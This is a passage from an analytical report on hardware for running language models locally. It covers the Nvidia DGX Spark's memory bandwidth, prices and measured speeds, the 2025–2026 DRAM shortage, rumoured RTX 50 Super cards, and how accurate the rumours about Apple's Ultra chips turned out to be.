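People guessed all three. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article correctly doubted that the bus was wider than 256 bits. Others in January expected about 512 GB/s. Ars Technica's article, partly reposted in Pixelsham's *Nvidia unveils $3,000 desktop AI computer for home LLM researchers*, judged that Llama 3.1 70B "could probably run comfortably" on the machine, which would have been a fair description at 546 GB/s.

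On 18 March Nvidia renamed the computer DGX Spark and opened reservations. The press release (Nvidia, 2025) still left out the memory bandwidth. It gave only the bandwidth of the link between the main processor and the graphics processor, which Nvidia put at five times that of fifth-generation PCIe, the usual connection for a graphics card. That link is faster than the memory, so it doesn't limit how fast the machine generates text.

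The specification page listed a 256-bit memory bus and 273 GB/s of bandwidth. Hardware Corner (2025) quoted a disappointed commenter who thought a $3,000 machine needed about 500 GB/s, and pointed out that AMD's Ryzen AI Max offered 256 GB/s in cheaper machines. It also forecast that the Spark would probably generate about 3 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, as machines with similar specifications did. Seven months later, LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025) measured 2.7.

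Some buyers didn't accept the published figure. In August 2025, participants in *DGX Spark Release Updates*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, argued that the machine must also contain the stacked memory of Nvidia's data-centre cards. One of them reasoned that 128 GB of LPDDR5X could not hold 200 billion parameters, so Nvidia would never have made the claim without stacked memory. In fact 128 GB is enough, because 200 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each take 108 GB. Another participant correctly replied that the chip had only LPDDR5X.

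### Dates and prices

The Spark went on sale on 15 October 2025, five months late. In March, ServeTheHome's *This is the ASUS Ascent GX10 a NVIDIA GB10 Mini PC* (2025) had given summer as the expected release. Nvidia did not explain the delay to the people who had reserved a Spark, and one wrote on the forum that the silence made him suspect a quality problem.

| Date | Price of the 128 GB machine from Nvidia | Status |
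|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | from $3,000 | announced for May |
| March 2025 | $3,999 | open for reservation |
| 15 October 2025 | $3,999 | on sale |
| February 2026 | $4,699 | on sale |
| October 2026 | about $6,950 | on sale, with a 64 GB version from other makers at $4,999 |

Nvidia first raised the price within ten weeks of the announcement, before it had sold any machines. TechRadar's *Project Digits is now DGX Spark* reported that Nvidia's reservation page also listed an Asus version at $2,999, with the same chip and memory but 1 TB of storage instead of 4 TB. The announced starting price of $3,000 therefore still held, but for the Asus version rather than Nvidia's own. The Asus had risen only to $3,267 by February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*.

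Nvidia blamed the later increases, which were abrupt, on the worldwide shortage of memory. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, wrote that buyers could still find a Spark for close to its launch price in September 2026. On 2 October Nvidia announced the 64 GB version, which costs $1,000 more than the 128 GB machine had a year earlier. Funk lists the 128 GB version at $6,995, while ASCII.jp's *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に* (2026) lists it at $6,950. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, shops that month were asking roughly $7,000 to $9,000 for machines with the same chip.

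Koduri's joke about doubling the dollars implied a price of $6,000. That was closer to the October 2026 price than Nvidia's own figure was, but for a reason he could not have had in mind.

### What the missing number meant for speed

Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025) has measurements from the week after launch. Ollama Explorer lists files in the tested formats at 43 GB and 4.9 GB for the two sizes of Llama 3.1, so the decode formula applies directly. The table also includes LMSYS's 8-bit measurement and Ollama's measurement of a mixture-of-experts model.

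| Model | Read per token | Ceiling at 273 GB/s | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8 bits | 70 GB | 3.9 tokens/s | 2.7 tokens/s | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4 bits | 43 GB | 6.3 tokens/s | 4.4 tokens/s | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | 4.9 GB | 56 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4 bits | about 2.8 GB | 98 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s | 42% |

The dense models all reach about 70 percent of the ceiling, across a fourteen-fold range of sizes and two inference engines. Haberl recorded a higher share, 86 to 88 percent, on a workstation card. The Spark's graphics processor shares its memory with the main processor, which may explain part of the difference. Anyone who had known the bandwidth in January could have predicted these speeds closely by taking a third off the ceiling.

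Llama 3.1 70B did not run comfortably, because at 4.4 tokens a second it generated text slightly slower than people read. That speed requires about 0.6 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of the advertised petaflop.

Comparisons with other hardware also suggest that memory bandwidth limits the Spark's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* notes that the GB10 has as many graphics cores as the RTX 5070, which reads its memory at 672 GB/s, compared with the Spark's 273 GB/s. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* found that the Spark and a Mac Mini with Apple's M4 Pro chip both generated about 45 tokens a second with gpt-oss-20b. The Mac Mini has the same memory bandwidth as the Spark but much less computing power.

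The Spark's computing speed does help with prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt. LMSYS measured 803 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, so a 10,000-token document takes about 12 seconds. The estimate for an M5 Max laptop was 31 seconds. Someone who mostly asks short questions about long documents may find the Spark quick.

Software also affected the results, especially for the mixture-of-experts model. ServeTheHome got 14.5 tokens a second from gpt-oss-120b with an untuned copy of Ollama. Ollama's own test, with newer firmware and a newer version of the software, got 41, and Nvidia reports 55 with llama.cpp. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, the nearly fourfold range on the same chip is wider than the twofold gap between a 256-bit and a 512-bit bus, so the missing bandwidth figure would have settled the forecast only for dense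 models.

### "Up to 200 billion parameters"

Nvidia's claim about model size was true only for models stored at 4 bits, as *AI Supercomputer on Your Desk* pointed out in January 2025. At that precision, a 200-billion-parameter model leaves about 20 GB of memory for the operating system and the context.

The problem with these claims is speed, as it was with AMD's claim about 300-billion-parameter models. A dense model of 200 billion parameters has a ceiling of 2.5 tokens a second on the Spark. At 70 percent of that ceiling, it would write about 1.8 tokens a second and take roughly three hours to produce a 20,000-token answer. The problem is worse for the claim about two linked machines. In January 2025, readers would have associated the 405-billion figure with Llama 3.1 405B, the best-known open-weight model of that size. At 4 bits, that model fills about 220 GB of the machines' combined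 256 GB. The ceiling is 1.2 tokens a second if each machine holds half the layers and waits for the other, and it would be 2.5 even if both could read their memory at the same time for every token.

A mixture of experts with 10 billion active parameters raises the maximum speed to about 50 tokens a second, fast enough to make the machine Nvidia described useful. But when Nvidia announced it, the best models that fit in 128 GB were dense. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture of experts, in August 2025, two months before the Spark went on sale. The delay gave other companies time to release models that suited the hardware. If Nvidia had shipped in May as planned, the first buyers would have spent the summer running slow models.

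Memory bandwidth, which Nvidia left out of its January 2025 announcement, has become more important to most owners than the advertised memory capacity. Tom's Hardware attributes the 64 GB version partly to the arrival of strong small models such as Qwen3.8 27B, which fits in 32 GB with a limited context. Nvidia says the 64 GB version runs models of up to 100 billion parameters, according to ASCII.jp. Both versions have a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, which limits Qwen3.8 27B, at about 15 GB, to at most 18 tokens a second, and more likely 13.

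### What Nvidia built it for

In Nvidia's defence, it never promised a fast chatbot for the home, although calling the machine a "personal AI supercomputer" invited people to expect one. From the first announcement, it named researchers, data scientists and students as the customers and described a machine for trying out and adapting models before moving them to a data centre. The Spark runs CUDA, the programming platform that most AI software uses, so the same code works on the Spark and in the data centre.

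Memory capacity matters more in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on their own examples, because the computer has to hold both the model and the results it needs for adjusting it. Nvidia tested fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't fit on a 32 GB gaming card, using QLoRA, a method that keeps the compressed model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Nvidia's post gives two speeds, 5,079 tokens a second in the text and 760 in the table. The table includes its formula, so the lower figure is safer. At that rate, a pass through a million tokens of examples takes about 22 minutes.

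Developers also often run many requests at once, which raises total speed despite the memory bandwidth limit, because the computer reads the parameters from memory once and applies them to every request in the batch. With Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, LMSYS measured 20.5 tokens a second for one request and 368 in total for 32. The gain depends on the software. In *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, an owner sent eight requests at once to a mixture-of-experts model for programming. The total rose from 75 to 289 tokens a second under the inference engine vLLM but stayed at about 60 under Ollama. Batching would help someone running several coding agents at once, but not someone using a single chat window.

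Nvidia also promotes using Sparks in pairs. Two of them ran Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model, at 11.7 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With overhead, the model needs more than 120 GB at the precision used, which is more than a single Spark can hold. A pair cost about $8,000 at launch and nearly $14,000 in October 2026. One large Mac Studio can hold the same model and reads its memory about three times as fast as a Spark. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes using the two machines together, because the Spark is strong at prefill and the Mac at decode.

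Tom's Hardware's reviewer liked the Spark and thought $4,000 was a competitive price for a versatile developer's machine, but suggested a Mac Studio for anyone who only wanted to generate text. LMSYS recommended the Spark for prototyping and experiments. Both recommendations are consistent with how Nvidia described the product.

### The chip in a laptop

Rumours of an Nvidia processor for ordinary PCs, which leakers called the N1X, had circulated long before Nvidia announced Project DIGITS. In January 2025, enthusiasts expected the chip later that year. In the August 2025 forum thread, the participant who correctly ruled out stacked memory also wrote that the GB10 was the N1X under another name, and that Nvidia had not designed it mainly for workstations.

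No N1X laptop came out in 2025. Nvidia announced the machines at the Computex trade fair in 2026 under the name RTX Spark, and they reached reviewers and shops that autumn. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes them as built around the N1X, with up to 128 GB of unified memory and prices up to $6,000. The leakers were right about the name and the kind of product, but their date was wrong by most of a year. The technology was already on sale in a desktop in October 2025.

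The laptop was rumoured for 2025, and by the time it arrived, newer models were available to run on it. A Windows Central writer who used Lenovo's version as his everyday laptop in October 2026 installed Qwen3.8 27B, which did not exist in 2025, in about five minutes.

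## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 and the graphics cards that were expected

Nvidia blamed the DGX Spark's price rises on a worldwide shortage of memory chips. The same shortage made Nvidia's gaming cards far more expensive. It also seems to have delayed new cards with more memory, which buyers were still waiting for in December 2026.

### How the shortage arose

DRAM is the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Its types include DDR5 for desktop PCs, LPDDR5X for thin laptops, GDDR7 for graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in data-centre cards. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM and can shift factory capacity from one type to another.

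Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that a gigabyte of HBM takes about as much of that capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5, and that the ratio would rise with later generations of HBM. At that ratio, a factory that makes only DDR5 would produce nearly 7 percent fewer gigabytes in total if it moved a tenth of its capacity to HBM.

Demand for ordinary memory was rising at the same time. Burch (2026) writes in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* that electronics companies cut their safety stocks in summer 2025 because of uncertainty over tariffs. That autumn, cloud and AI companies drew up their data-centre budgets for 2026 and began buying. By early December the industry had about three weeks' supply of DRAM left, down from nine and a half in July.

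In October 2025 OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month. That is about 70 percent of what the two companies could produce in early 2026, although a South Korean presidential adviser said the 900,000 figure was for 2029. Memory prices rose further on the news.

Micron announced in December that it would wind down Crucial, its brand of memory for home computers, to serve larger customers. Samsung and SK hynix told investment banks that they would be careful about expanding, according to a Korean newspaper report summarised in TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). New factories also take years to build. Micron expected its new Idaho plant to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho plant to be running by the end of 2028, and its New York site to start supplying memory in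 2030 or later.

Burch also suggests that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs so that people can't run models at home. Burch estimates that OpenAI's 10-gigawatt data-centre project needs about 3 million wafers, less than 30 percent of a year's supply under the agreements. But Burch's inputs, 3 million server boards at half a wafer each, give only 1.5 million. Either way, the full 900,000 wafers a month probably won't be available until close to 2029, and a company that expects to keep growing has an ordinary reason to reserve supply early. Burch calls this the most straightforward explanation, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI is trying to keep people from running models at home.

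### How far prices rose

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, forecasts the contract prices that large buyers negotiate with memory makers. The table shows its forecasts for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM.

| Quarter | Forecast rise over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23%, then 45–50% |
| January to March 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% |
| July to September 2026 | 13–18% |
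| October to December 2026 | 10–15% |

TrendForce (2025) made the first revision in late October, and SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported the second four weeks later. The revision for early 2026 comes from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), which also forecast that the price of the LPDDR5X used in laptops would rise by about 90 percent that quarter. The two later forecasts are in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Swain's *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026).

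Multiplied together, the final forecasts imply that prices rose by a factor of 3.4 to 4, even without counting spring 2026. Two rough checks support this estimate. Micron's quarterly revenue grew from $9.3 billion to $41.5 billion in the year to spring 2026, according to ABC Money's *Micron's Memory Supply Shortage to Persist to 2028, Buyback Returns* (2026), while the company planned to ship only about 20 percent more memory in 2026. At retail, a gigabyte of DDR5 cost more than four times as much in autumn 2026 as in 2025, going by the Micro Center and Engadget prices.

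Professional forecasts of these prices were badly wrong even a few months ahead. TrendForce's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 roughly quadrupled before the quarter ended. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) acknowledged that prices in early 2026 passed the highest scenario analysts had modelled, the "AI Stretch Case". In the spring, PC Gamer reported that shop prices for DDR5 were falling sharply in the United States, Europe and China, but contract prices held, and shop prices were high again by autumn.

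### When it might end

Micron has pushed back its forecast of when the shortage will end by more time than has passed between forecasts. In December 2025 it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026. By June 2026 it expected this to last beyond 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). In late September its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that 2027 and 2028 would both be much tighter than 2026 and that the company had no "line of sight" to a return to balance. He repeated the warning about both years at an investor conference around the start of December.

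Micron has committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output. The head of its Japanese subsidiary said buyers get only about half the DRAM they ask for, according to TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026). SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

Independent analysts are more optimistic. In September the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). On 27 November TrendForce published two scenarios, described in UDN's *兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In the base case, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the other, they start falling in the last quarter of 2027 and drop further in 2028.

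TrendForce's reasons are mostly about demand. Makers of phones and PCs can't afford further price increases, and Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, though North American ones have offset most of the cuts. Power limits, tighter American export rules and less generous financing from Nvidia for smaller cloud companies could all slow the building of data centres. On the supply side, the new factories will be producing by then.

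Digitec's *DRAM-Preise könnten 2028 erstmals wieder fallen* explains part of the disagreement. The makers' statements cover all memory, including HBM, while TrendForce's forecast covers only conventional DRAM. The makers also negotiate better prices when customers expect scarcity. But prices falling throughout 2028 would be hard to reconcile with Micron's statement that supply will be tighter in 2028 than in 2026, so one of the two forecasts is probably wrong.

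It is hard to say whether the memory shortage will worsen in 2028, as Micron's CEO expects, or give way to a downturn, as TrendForce forecasts. Micron has an interest in the answer, but its 26 multiyear supply agreements, many with minimum prices, are better evidence than an opinion. According to Thomas, in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*, Bank of America had cited comments that a TrendForce analyst made on 10 November as a sign that the boom might avoid a downturn in 2028. Seventeen days after those comments, TrendForce was forecasting a downturn.

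For somebody planning to buy a home machine, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because neither expects conventional DRAM to get much cheaper before the end of 2027. Contract prices would then have to fall by more than 70 percent to return to their autumn 2025 level. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* adds that consumers would feel any relief only several months after it began.

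### The RTX 50 Super

Nvidia often releases "Super" versions of its gaming cards partway through a generation. For the RTX 50 generation, leakers described three such cards with 18 GB or 24 GB of memory. Each GDDR7 chip uses 32 bits of a card's memory bus, so the bus fixes the number of chips. The RTX 5070 has six 2 GB chips, or 12 GB, and the RTX 5080 has eight, or 16 GB. Replacing them with 3 GB chips gives the leaked 18 GB and 24 GB without changing the graphics processor.

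The extra 8 GB on the larger card would have mattered a good deal for language models. Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 15 GB, which leaves about 1 GB for the context and everything else on a 16 GB card but would leave about 9 GB on a 24 GB card.

| Date of report | What the rumour said | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2026 | Launch slipping from 2026 to early 2027, though other leakers still expected 2026 | Cost of GDDR7 |
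| 17 July 2026 | Graphics chips already with card makers, but launch on hold | Shortage of GDDR7 |
| 3 November 2026 | January 2027 launch of the 24 GB RTX 5080 Super very unlikely | Card makers had not received design details due in October |
| 12 November 2026 | 24 GB RTX 5080 Super cancelled | Cost of 3 GB chips |

The June report is Tech Times' *RTX 50 Super Reportedly Slipping to 2027* (2026), and the July report is Lilly's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* (2026). TechRadar published both November reports, *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* and *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims*.

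By early December 2026 no RTX 50 Super card had gone on sale, and the RTX 5080 still had 16 GB of memory. Nvidia had not announced the Super cards, so they were not officially late, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it cancelled a product or only dropped an option it had been considering. The July and November stories are also hard to reconcile, because it would be odd for card makers that already had the chips in July to still be waiting for design details in November.

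The rumours look better supported than they are, because many of them come from the same source, and a claim that appears on four websites may trace back to one anonymous post. Both TechRadar articles rely on VideoCardz, which was passing on reports from Benchlife, a Taiwanese site, and Board Channels, a Chinese forum. Silva's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly delayed due to GDDR7 pricing* also relies on VideoCardz.

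Still, the explanation is plausible. *NVIDIA RTX 5080 24GB Reportedly Cancelled Over Cost Of GDDR7 Memory* puts the price of a 3 GB chip at three times that of a 2 GB chip. With eight chips on the card, Nvidia would pay three times as much for 50 percent more memory. TrendForce's reports on graphics memory also support the explanation. In July it found that demand for GDDR7 had been weaker than expected, but prices rose anyway because the makers had moved capacity to other products. By the end of September, AI chips were the main source of demand for GDDR7, and output was limited because makers were using their most advanced production lines for server memory, according to UDN's *AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢*.

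### The RTX 60 and the price of an RTX 5090

The RTX 60 generation had not arrived either, and the RTX 5090 was still Nvidia's top gaming card in November 2026. The simplest forecast assumes the same 27-month gap that separated the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, which would put the RTX 5090's successor in April 2027. One interval is weak evidence, and memory prices are a reason to expect a later date. If 24 GB of GDDR7 is too expensive for a refreshed RTX 5080, a new generation with more memory would have the same problem.

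Meanwhile, the price of the existing RTX 5090 has risen from $1,999 at launch to $9,400 in the United States in October 2026, according to TechSpot price tracking reported by TechRadar. In November, TechRadar wrote that it had come close to $10,000. The card costs more than a DGX Spark, which has four times the memory. The RTX 5080, which has half the memory of the RTX 5090, cost $2,200, more than the RTX 5090 did at launch.

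Memory costs alone can't explain a rise of $7,400. At the DDR5 shop price of autumn 2026, 32 GB costs $434. Even if GDDR7 were five times as expensive, the memory on the card would cost less than $2,200. Most of the increase must have other causes, probably the small number of cards on sale and demand from buyers who can earn money with them. Nvidia also raised its gaming card prices in August, and AMD followed within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*).

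Price changes this large affect how to interpret forecasts such as Osman's, which were otherwise good, because a lag measured on a fixed machine no longer applies to a fixed budget. Somebody who bought an RTX 5090 in October 2026, once a model close to Osman's target fitted on it, paid more than four times the launch price, while somebody who already owned one got the improvement for nothing.

### What the memory roadmaps got right

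Memory technology has been much easier to predict. Standards bodies and manufacturers publish specifications for new kinds of memory years before they reach consumers, because processor designers need them early. Micron said in December 2025 that it was sending device makers samples of LPDDR6, which it said would be more than 50 percent faster than its predecessor, LPDDR5X. The 3 GB GDDR7 chip also arrived as planned, and Nvidia uses it in the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB.

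A forecaster who relied on the roadmap to predict that 3 GB graphics memory chips would exist by 2026 was right. The further prediction that Nvidia would therefore sell a 24 GB gaming card that year for about $1,000, the RTX 5080's launch price, was wrong, though it had seemed almost as safe. The chip worked, but its makers could earn more by using their factories for something else.

Moor Insights & Strategy's *AI is Reshaping Modern PC Designs*, an industry analysis from 2026, makes a similar forecast for laptops. Most laptops have a 128-bit memory bus that delivers about 150 GB/s. Qualcomm has moved to 192 bits in one family of chips, AMD and Nvidia sell 256-bit designs, and Apple's M5 Max has 512 bits. The firm expects buses of 256 bits and more to spread within 18 months, and wider buses combined with LPDDR6 to become mainstream in 2027 and 2028.

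If that happens, a typical laptop's memory bandwidth would triple to about 450 GB/s, because the bus would be twice as wide and the memory 50% faster. The upper limit on Qwen3.8 27B's speed would rise from 10 to 30 tokens a second.

Space is the one obstacle the analysis identifies. A 256-bit bus needs about eight shielded channels with wires of equal length, each under 25 mm, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor, where most laptops have their fans and heat pipes. Apple avoids this by putting the memory in the same package as the processor, but other manufacturers will have to rearrange the inside of the machine. Engineers usually solve this kind of problem in a product generation or two, so the forecast about buses seems reasonable.

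The price of the memory attached to those buses is much less certain, because servers now use LPDDR too. Micron sells low-power server memory modules of up to 192 GB, which use a third of the power of ordinary ones. By Burch's figures, a single Nvidia server board carries 480 GB of LPDDR5X, nearly as much as four DGX Sparks. Servers will probably use LPDDR6 as well.

Large cloud companies can pay more for memory than household buyers can. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take up 47 percent of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Since it expected their total capital spending to grow by half, their memory spending would more than double in a year. TrendForce thought household buyers had reached their limit by July. Micron's only unit to ship less memory in the company's latest quarter was its consumer business, yet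 that business had an 88 percent margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron therefore has little reason to lower prices to win those buyers back.

In response to the shortage, cloud companies have moved some servers to smaller memory modules, and Nvidia now sells a version of the Spark with half the memory. TrendForce expects that the supply of DRAM for PCs may shrink in 2027, when the wider buses are supposed to become more common. Many of the first laptops with these buses may therefore have faster memory but no more of it than the laptops they replace. That would suit a 15 GB dense model much better than a mixture-of-experts model that needs 80 GB.

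## Apple's Ultra chips: rumours, release dates and measured speed

Most laptops may not get a wide memory bus until 2027 or 2028, but Apple already sells a small desktop computer with one, the Mac Studio. Its most expensive version has an Ultra chip, which joins two of the Max chips that Apple puts in its top laptops. Apple usually announces a computer only weeks before selling it, so anyone planning further ahead depends on rumours. Most rumours that give dates start with Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter whose newsletter other websites summarise. He covered two generations of Ultra chip in enough detail for readers to check his forecasts against the machines.

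### The M4 Ultra that Apple skipped

At the end of 2024, Apple's best laptops had M4 chips, while the Mac Studio still had the M2 Ultra. Wccftech's *Apple’s Next-Gen M4 Ultra Chip With Mind-Blowing Performance Gains* reported that Gurman expected a Mac Studio with an M4 Ultra in the second half of 2025. Early in 2025 he revised this to the first half of the year, probably late spring, according to 9to5Mac. That February, a MacRumors buyer's guide said there was "no plan for an M3 chip" in the Mac Studio.

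On 4 March Gurman reported that the new Mac Studio might arrive that week and that its top chip could be an M3 Ultra, according to iClarified's *New Mac Studio Could Arrive This Week [Gurman]* (2025). Apple (2025) announced the M3 Ultra the next day, although a reader commenting under MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M4 Max and M3 Ultra Chips Could Launch* (2025) had reasonably argued that the chip made no sense because the M4 had replaced the M3 months earlier.

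Apple's representatives said that not every generation gets an Ultra, according to T0@st, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp. The M4 Max reportedly lacks the connector that joins two chips into an Ultra. Gurman said Apple was reluctant to design an M4 Ultra from scratch because it would be expensive and the Mac Studio sells in small numbers.

A forecaster who trusted the rumour would also have overestimated the speed by a third and predicted half the maximum memory. The M4 Max reads 546 GB of memory a second, so two of them would read 1,092 GB, enough for 27 tokens a second with a dense 40 GB model. The M3 Ultra reads 819 GB a second, which limits it to 20 tokens a second with the same model. Two Max chips of either generation would have at most 256 GB of memory, but Apple offered the M3 Ultra with up to 512 GB.

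### Dates and specifications for the M5 Ultra

Rumours about the next Ultra began in autumn 2025. Sohail, in *M5 Ultra Being Prepared For A Mac Studio Refresh In 2026*, rated the claim 85 percent likely on Wccftech's rumour scale. Cult of Mac's *Mac Studio to get M5 Ultra power in 2026* listed expected specifications of at least 32 processor cores, at least 80 graphics cores, more than 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth and up to 768 GB of memory.

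Gurman then said he expected the M5 Ultra in "the middle of the year", according to 9to5Mac's *M5 Mac mini and Mac Studio launch timing revealed in new report*. TweakTown's *Apple to unleash M5 Pro, M5 Max, M5 Ultra chips* quotes the same passage in full, but its headline gives the date as the first half of 2026.

The expected date then moved several times. In early February 2026 Gurman wrote that the Mac Studio would follow "not long after" Apple's first new Macs of the year, which TechRepublic's *Mac Studio 2026* read as March or April. By 8 March he again expected it in the middle of the year, according to AppleInsider's *Mac Studio set to get its M5 update next this summer*. In April he reported a delay to about October, which AppleInsider's *Mac Studio, touchscreen MacBook Pro delayed by memory shortages* attributed entirely to the memory shortage. In June, MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Mac Studio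 Could Launch in 2026 With Up to 768GB* (2026) doubted that it would arrive even by October, since buyers of the old model already faced waits that long.

Apple announced the new Mac Studio on 25 August 2026 and took orders the same day, according to MacTech's *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (2026). Deliveries began on 22 September, and Apple promised a 512 GB version for late October.

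| | Forecast and its date | What Apple did | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | during 2026 (November 2025) | on sale 22 September 2026 | none |
| Release | middle of the year (late 2025, again in March 2026) | on sale 22 September 2026 | about 3 months too early |
| Release | March or April (February 2026) | on sale 22 September 2026 | 5 to 6 months too early |
| Release | around October (April 2026) | on sale 22 September 2026 | 1 to 5 weeks too late |
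| Announcement | October at the earliest (1 August 2026) | announced 25 August 2026 | at least 5 weeks too late |
| Graphics cores | 80 (June 2026) | 80 | none |
| Memory bandwidth | above 1 TB/s (November 2025) | 1.2 TB/s | none |
| Largest memory | up to 768 GB (November 2025 to August 2026) | 256 GB at launch, 512 GB from 28 October | 50 percent too high |
| Price with 512 GB | $9,499, if the M3 Ultra's price had held | $22,299 | 57 percent too low |

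The forecasts did not improve steadily as the launch approached. Gurman's late-2025 estimate was closer than his February one. On 1 August, 24 days before the announcement, Burkhardt (2026), in *Mac Studio*, still repeated the forecast that October was the earliest likely date.

The best early date came from leaked macOS code that AppleInsider received in October 2025, which pointed to a new Mac Studio in summer 2026. Apple announced the machine that summer, and the first buyers received it as the season ended. One success could be luck, but the code came from Apple's own software plans, while most of the other reports repeated Gurman.

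Gurman's October report may have been accurate when he wrote it. Cult of Mac quotes him as saying "there's a belief internally that the new models won't ship until around October". That describes a plan, which Apple can change. But for someone deciding whether to wait for a new machine, it makes no difference whether the reporter or the company was wrong.

The rumoured specifications were much more accurate, but they also added little. By March 2026 Apple had announced the M5 Max, with an 18-core processor, up to 40 graphics cores and 614 GB/s of bandwidth. Doubling those numbers gives 36 processor cores, 80 graphics cores and 1,228 GB/s, which match the M5 Ultra that Apple (2026) described in August, a chip made of two M5 Max chips. The M4 generation had no Ultra, however, so nobody outside Apple could be sure there would be an M5 Ultra. The useful part of the rumour was that the chip existed,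 which Gurman reported correctly about ten months ahead.

### The memory Apple sold

Apple tested a 768 GB option, according to the June report, but has never sold it. Burkhardt had warned that supply might not allow it, and AppleInsider had said in March that any very large option was unlikely.

The same caution applies to the next Ultra. MacRumors' *Mac Studio M7 Ultra Expected in 2028 With Better Cooling* (2026) reports that Apple will skip the larger M6 chips and release an M7 Ultra in 2028. Cult of Mac's *How Apple could fix a major Mac Studio memory problem* says the chip could support up to 1.5 TB of memory, but Apple may not sell that much if memory stays expensive.

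The maximum memory Apple offered in a new Mac Studio fell in 2026. Apple had sold a 512 GB model for $9,499 since March 2025. In March 2026 it withdrew that option and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. By May it had withdrawn the 256 GB option too. For the next four months the M3 Ultra came only with 96 GB, less than the 128 GB in Apple's top laptop.

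The new model brought the memory back but cost much more, especially at the top.

| Mac Studio with an Ultra chip | M3 Ultra, at 2025 prices | M5 Ultra | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GB, cheapest chip | $3,999 | $5,499 | 38% |
| 256 GB, top chip, 2 TB of storage | $7,499 | $11,299 | 51% |
| 512 GB, top chip, 1 TB of storage | $9,499 | $22,299 | 135% |

The prices in the middle row come from Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. 9to5Mac described the $5,499 model as a $200 increase, which is also correct, because Apple had already raised the M3 Ultra from $3,999 to $5,299 in June. The new model costs $1,500 more than the M3 Ultra did in 2025.

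TechRadar calculates that going from 96 GB to 512 GB costs $37 per extra gigabyte, compared with less than $10 on the M3 Ultra. That is 3.9 times as much, roughly in line with the rise in memory costs over the same year. The last 256 GB cost even more, at about $45 a gigabyte. In August, MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) correctly predicted that the 512 GB machine would cost "well above" $10,000, but this was too vague to be of much use for budgeting.

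Apple opened orders for the 512 GB version on 28 October, as promised. TechRadar gave delivery dates from late November to early December, while Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) found a wait of seven to eight weeks on Apple's site, which meant delivery in the second half of December. In November, Tom's Hardware found that the wait for a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra had grown to 13 to 15 weeks, so a machine ordered then would arrive in about February 2027, nearly half a year after Apple announced it.

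### How often Apple's leakers are right

A few people have tried to count how many Apple rumours came true. The largest count came from AppleTrack, a website that scored leakers claim by claim. In March 2022 it rated Gurman 86.4 percent accurate, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo 72.5 percent and the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes 62.5 percent.

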